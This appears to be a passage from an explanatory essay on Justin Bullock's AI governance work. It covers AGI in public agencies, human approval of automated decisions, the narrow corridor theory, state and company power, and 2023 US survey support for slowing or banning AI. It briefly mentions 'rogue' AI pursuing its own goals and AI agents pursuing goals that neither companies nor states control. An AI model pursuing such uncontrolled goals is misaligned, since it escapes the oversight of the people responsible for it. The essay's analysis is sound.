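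Even if AGI were better than officials at every task, an agency could still get more done by leaving some tasks to officials. Suppose a fixed amount of computing can process 100 tax returns or 10 welfare assessments in a day, while an official can process 10 returns or 5 assessments. In the time it takes to do one assessment, the machine could process 10 returns, but the official could process only 2. If computing is scarce, the agency therefore gets more done by giving officials the assessments. Economists call this comparative advantage. It matters less if computing gets very cheap, but how cheap it will get is an empirical question that a definition of AGI doesn't settle.

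An agency that wanted to know whether an AI agent is both cheaper and fairer than its officials would find very little evidence. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for agents built on language models. Benchmarks are the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The team looked for tests that used realistic public-sector work, followed a whole process and reported both cost and fairness, and found none. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 2% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. The reviewing model often disagreed with human experts about which tests followed a whole process, but it tended to accept more tests than they did, so its errors are unlikely to have hidden many good ones. The review does not show that AI agents make worse decisions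 than officials.

### What does human approval add?

If a machine judges better than the official who approves its decisions, requiring approval could make the decisions less accurate. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases where the machine is right 98% of the time, the official is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 116. The machine will be right in 98 of those and the official in 18. An official who always overrules the machine will introduce 98 errors to correct 18, and one who never overrules it will correct none. Approval improves accuracy only if the official can tell which disagreements are the machine's mistakes.

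Accountability is another reason to want a person involved. Schmitz and Bryson argue that government depends on being able to hold someone responsible, which works because people care about penalties such as losing a job or going to prison. An AI system may respond to incentives, but its operators can change or delete that response, so punishing it has no reliable effect. Bullock, Hammond and Krier also note that nobody can punish an AI as they would a person. When a person signs a decision, a citizen, court or minister has someone to question.

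But a signature alone can be unfair to the person who signs. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. They hold that officials can fairly answer for an AI system's output only if they can check it. If a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can read the documents to see whether the list is right, without understanding how the model works inside. Schmitz and Bryson believe such checks will always be possible in a bureaucracy, because people can read both the laws that go in and the decisions that come out.

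That seems too optimistic. A letter refusing someone a benefit may be easy to read but very hard to check, especially if the system weighed more evidence than an official could read in a month. By Schmitz and Bryson's own standard, the official could not then fairly take responsibility for the decision. Checking the system's decisions is hardest where it most outperforms people, which is also where the AGI paper predicts the largest gains.

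Human approval is better justified as a limit on power. An official who cannot improve on a system's forecasts may still recognise an unlawful order and refuse to sign it. To do this, the official needs the freedom to say no, time to read the case and protection from being fired for refusing.

Existing institutions are poorly prepared for this. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Compliance teams there usually approved a project at set moments, such as its launch or the addition of a new feature, and paid less attention afterwards. An AI agent takes too many actions for that to work, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend continuous oversight by the departments that use the agents, with some central control. The sample is small, and all six had attended a course on AI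 that Schmitz coordinated. Still, they described staff who were already overloaded and saw extra oversight duties as a burden. If such staff must handle hundreds of high-stakes approvals a week under Bullock's rule, many of the approvals will probably be a formality.

### Can anyone measure the corridor?

A warning that AGI may push countries out of the corridor would be more useful if we knew where its edges are. Acemoglu and Robinson described countries' paths in words but did not plot them. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to plot them by having four language models score state power and society's power from 0 to 10 in twelve countries for each decade up to 2020. Most of the resulting positions roughly matched the theory. For example, the United Kingdom stayed inside the corridor, while China and Iran moved into state dominance.

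Songhori then compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. The scores for society's power matched V-Dem's closely in China (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and France (0.87), but not in the United States (−0.10), where V-Dem's ratings hardly change. For state power, the correlation between decade-to-decade changes was below 0.2 in seven of the twelve countries, partly because the V-Dem measure covers only control of territory, which established states already have. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because V-Dem's ratings were probably in the models' training data.

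Songhori drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so the scores can suggest that a state is gaining power faster than society, but not that it has left the corridor. For now, the paper's central warning cannot be tested. Narrower measures would be more practical, such as how many automated decisions a citizen can appeal to a person, or how often courts overturn them.

The corridor also has no obvious place for AI companies. The paper's absent Leviathan is a state that has lost ground to "non-state actors", which could mean citizens' groups, criminals or a very large firm. Citizens are no freer when a firm becomes more powerful than the state. The two failures could happen together if a government watched its citizens closely using systems it could not run without one supplier. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier could use such dependence for blackmail.

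### Is AGI the right starting point?

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected in 2025 to framing policy around AGI. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. In its view, talk of AGI helps companies attract investment and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm present systems do. It also complained that people who expect AGI to transform government rarely explain how.

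Bullock, Hammond and Krier do better on the last point, since they describe particular decisions, agency designs and voting methods. The audit software in their tax example was already in use. But their phrase "by definition" is a clear case of what AI Now objects to, because it assumes the benefits they needed to demonstrate.

AI Now also doubted that AGI was close, but progress since then has weakened its case. It dismissed FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, as a narrow measure that companies used to suggest they were nearing AGI. AI systems have since become much better at it. The AGI paper's evidence is just as old. Its examples included a model that solved 49% of a set of software problems and a system that solved four of the six problems at a mathematics olympiad. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems and reported that AI matched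 or surpassed human experts in a growing number of fields.

This progress makes the authors' question more urgent, but it gives little indication of whether agencies will use the technology well. The paper describes a tax department that tried a model for detecting bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the findings because it had no clear procedure for following them up.

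## Who should govern advanced AI, and how strictly?

The narrow corridor is a theory about states and their citizens, but private companies build the most powerful AI systems. A few months before the AGI paper appeared, Swati Srivastava, a political scientist at Purdue University, and Bullock considered how those companies share power with governments (*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, 2024).

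### States and companies gain power together

Srivastava and Bullock distinguish three kinds of power, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes. Instrumental power is direct influence, such as lobbying a politician. Structural power comes from holding a position that others depend on. Discursive power shapes what people want or regard as normal. A company selling a virtual-reality headset could use all three by lobbying against privacy rules, making the headset work best with its own phones, and persuading people that they need one.

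They then look for each kind of power in three areas of government: violence, markets and rights.

| Kind of power | What a state could gain from AI | What a company could gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Markets: software finds fraudulent Medicare claims. | Rights: an employer watches its staff more closely. |
| Structural | Violence: surveillance makes a population easier to control. | Markets: scarce data and computing power keep rivals out. |
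| Discursive | Rights: citizens come to accept facial recognition as the price of safety. | Violence: doorbell cameras that flag "strangers" make crime seem more common. |

These examples show how AI could increase someone's power, but not by how much. Discursive power is the hardest to check, because a company's effect on what people want is harder to measure than its lobbying budget.

Srivastava and Bullock reject the prediction that technology companies will replace states. The largest firms are richer than most countries, but none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. States guard these privileges, and fear of powerful companies gives them a reason to claim more control over AI. But they also need those companies for much of the work of governing. The European Union, for example, regulates American technology firms in the name of "digital sovereignty" while working with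 them to build its "sovereign cloud". States therefore seek authority over AI and also use it to assert their sovereignty.

Legal status does little, however, to protect a government that depends on one supplier. Srivastava and Bullock also acknowledge that AI agents might pursue goals that neither companies nor states control, which would give the term "sovereign AI" a meaning no government intended.

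### What Americans said in 2023

A government that regulates its own suppliers needs public support. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) studied that support in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The sample of 1,099 US adults, surveyed online between May and July 2023, matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

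Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Support for slowing AI averaged 4.79 across three statements, one for public campaigns to slow development, one for government regulation that slows it, and one against such regulation, which was reverse-scored. Support for bans averaged 4.71 across statements about banning AGI "smarter than humans", data centres large enough to train such systems, and sentience in robots or AIs.

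In an essay for Humanist Perspectives, *AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023), Bullock gave the results as percentages of people who at least somewhat supported each measure:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause in AI development | 69% |
| Regulation that slows AI development | 64% |
| A global ban on sentience in robots or AIs | 59% |
| A ban on AGI smarter than humans | 57% |
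| A global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 56% |

Bullock called the results "a bit of a shock" because he had expected Americans' pro-market leanings to limit support for regulation. Majorities did support it, but averages less than one point above neutral suggest that much of the support was mild. The wording may also have raised support slightly, since some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Support averaged 4.90 when people expressed it by agreeing with a statement for regulation, but the equivalent of 4.60 when they expressed it by disagreeing with a statement against regulation.

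The survey also did not define AGI, and 34% of respondents believed it already existed. People who supported a ban may therefore have had different systems in mind, from ChatGPT to a machine that could run a country.

### Why the two kinds of trust point in opposite directions

Bullock and his co-authors used regression to estimate how support differs between people who differ in one measured respect but are alike in the others. The estimates below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. The first figure means that people whose trust in government was one standard deviation higher had 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI. All the estimates adjust for age, gender, ethnicity, income, education, politics and exposure to AI.

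| | Slowing | Banning | Slowing, allowing for perceived risk | Banning, allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Bullock and colleagues explain their results in terms of trust. In their account, people who trust government expect it to oversee AI well, while people who trust AI companies see little need for oversight because they think the companies will behave responsibly without being forced to.

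Trust in government is linked to more support for regulation only when the analysis compares people with similar levels of trust in AI companies and in the technology. Before that adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or banning it (−0.01). People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. A politician who raised trust in every institution at once should therefore not expect more support for regulation.

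Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust itself, the estimates that allow for perceived risk fell to 0.08 for both policies. Much of the original link may therefore come from a belief that regulation is possible.

On that direct question, governments scored only 3.09 out of 7, below companies at 3.42. Many Americans apparently wanted the government to regulate AI even though they trusted it no more than the companies it would regulate. Perceived risk, which had by far the largest estimates, is therefore a more plausible explanation for their support than confidence in the government.

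These estimates don't show what causes what. Trusting AI companies might lead people to oppose regulation, but disliking regulation might also lead them to trust the companies. Something the survey did not measure, such as general optimism about technology, could produce both attitudes. Because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, a habit of giving high or low scores could also create correlations between largely unrelated answers.

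The researchers ran a standard check for that last problem and found no strong sign of it, but they did not consider the check conclusive. They cite an earlier work in which Nathan Favero and Bullock argued that the only remedy is data from an independent source. An experiment would test cause better. For example, researchers could show a random half of respondents a company's safety record and see whether their support for regulation changed.

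### How much the wording matters

The wording of a survey question can change the results a lot. In the AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast. Soon afterwards, in August 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 82% of people preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The institute's question was about what should happen next, and someone who finds the current pace tolerable may still choose "slower" over "faster".

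Questions about extinction show the same effect. In the AIMS survey, 44% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that AI was "likely to cause human extinction", while 52% were at least somewhat concerned about the possibility that it would end the human race, which a person can worry about without thinking it likely.

These figures are from 2023, and Bullock and colleagues warned that opinion might change quickly. For instance, the link between trusting companies and opposing a slowdown may no longer hold. White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in September 2026 to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and that OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal. People who trust those companies now have a reason to support a slowdown.

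### Scenarios and the economy in 2030

At Convergence Analysis, Bullock worked on how to choose policies when nobody knows how AI will develop. In March 2024, he and Elliot McKernon wrote about scenario planning, in which planners describe several possible futures and assess which policies would work in each. For example, a licensing law might work well if three companies can build dangerous systems but fail if thousands can.

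In June 2024, Bullock and Corin Katzke argued that AI governance needs a "theory of victory", which in military strategy means an account of how a plan's actions would lead to success. The idea is useful for judging a pause, which provides time but does not by itself make AI safer. Supporters of a pause need to say what researchers and governments should achieve before it ends.

Bullock wrote the report on the Threshold 2030 conference, which focused on economics, with Deric Cheng, Deger Turan and McKernon. It was published in February 2025 with the subtitle *Modeling AI Economic Futures*. Work of this kind can explore what would happen if, say, AI took over most office jobs by 2030, and can show which assumptions experts disagree about, but it cannot establish how likely that future is. Conference participants are not a representative sample of economists, and their agreement may reflect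 the scenarios the organisers gave them.

### Bullock's own case for regulation

Bullock gave his fullest personal account of the risks in the 2023 essay. He thought AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, though he considered the models of that time unlikely to cause extinction directly. Following Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, he divided the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, failures within organisations and "rogue" AI that pursues its own goals. He believed the first three were already causing harm.

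Bullock's argument for government action is economic. A company that rushes out an unsafe model earns the profit, while much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it. Economists call this a negative externality, and it gives the company too little reason to be careful. Bullock thought pressing ahead at full speed looked "more and more reckless" and that a range of policies might be needed. He mentioned licensing, bans on harmful uses and strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm even when they had not been negligent.

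He did not say which of these he preferred. He also described a far stricter plan from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters, limit the computing power anyone could use for training and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Bullock argued that the public supported several of the measures Yudkowsky proposed. The survey found support for a ban on large data centres, but none of the results he reported concerned military force. Reporting public support for a ban is also not the same as endorsing one.

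By 2025 Bullock's emphasis had shifted to preparing government. That was the main subject of *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, the ARI article in which he compared AGI to a hurricane. He warned against adopting AI too slowly as well as too fast. He attributed the prediction that AGI would arrive within several years to industry experts and gave no date of his own. The article is short and narrower in subject than the essay, so it does not show he had become less worried about catastrophe.

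### Objections to acting early and to slowing down

Bullock thinks it is easier to adapt policy before AGI arrives than in a crisis. The main objection is that early rules are hard to undo and may suit the wrong technology. For instance, a safety test required before release would not cover later changes in a model that kept learning from its users. People should also be more confident in a guess about the future before forcing it on millions of others than before acting on it privately. This objection is stronger against detailed rules than against Bullock's planning exercises, which require few resources and can cover several kinds of AI.

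A second group of critics accepts the need for safety but not for delay. Daniel Castro took this position in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. Bullock's externality argument does not settle whether a slowdown is needed, because liability or mandatory testing might make companies more careful without slowing them down. A slowdown is easier to justify if AI is improving faster than anyone can learn to test it.

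A harder objection to bans, which also follows from Bullock's work on free societies, is that they could give the state too much power. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman objected that the bill envisaged "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". They were not responding to Bullock, but a state with that much control could come close to the despotic Leviathan that he, Hammond and Krier warned about.

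How intrusive a ban would be depends partly on how much computing power it takes to build the forbidden system. If only a few enormous data centres could build it, inspectors could visit them without watching ordinary users. But training methods become more efficient, so Yudkowsky wanted the limit on computing power to fall over time. Each reduction would bring more computers under supervision, and a ban that began with a few companies could eventually require the kind of monitoring that Bullock wants privacy technology to prevent.

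### ARI and the fight over state laws

The positions of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) are not necessarily Bullock's. In *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*, ARI says it aims to protect the public while continuing to foster innovation. In *Our Priorities*, it calls for stronger whistleblower protection for staff at companies developing the most advanced AI. It also wants Congress to permanently establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

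ARI's most contested position is that federal law should not override, or pre-empt, state AI rules until strong federal protections exist. In a June 2025 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) examined how a proposed federal moratorium would affect state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and transparency by AI developers. It concluded that the moratorium's broad wording could eliminate many of these laws without replacing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News* lists a September 2026 story in The Hill about its new effort to promote AI policy in all 50 states.

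Supporters of pre-emption usually argue that 50 sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for small companies, and that one large state could end up setting policy for the whole country. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Castro described the wider choice as one between two possible political alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would restrain technology companies and the pace of AI, while pragmatists from both parties would promote American leadership and faster adoption.

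ARI's answer works well against a moratorium that replaces state laws with nothing. It is less decisive against a federal law that offers some protection, because the two sides would then have to agree on how much is enough. ARI has already rejected the White House framework for protecting too little. Rocco's *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids* summarises Carson's complaint that the framework leaves children, creators and communities exposed while halting the work of state legislators.

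The dispute also affects the decisions Bullock first studied. Government agencies' own use of AI was one of the five areas in ARI's report. If a state law gave benefit claimants the right to have a person review an automated refusal, a broad moratorium might remove that right.
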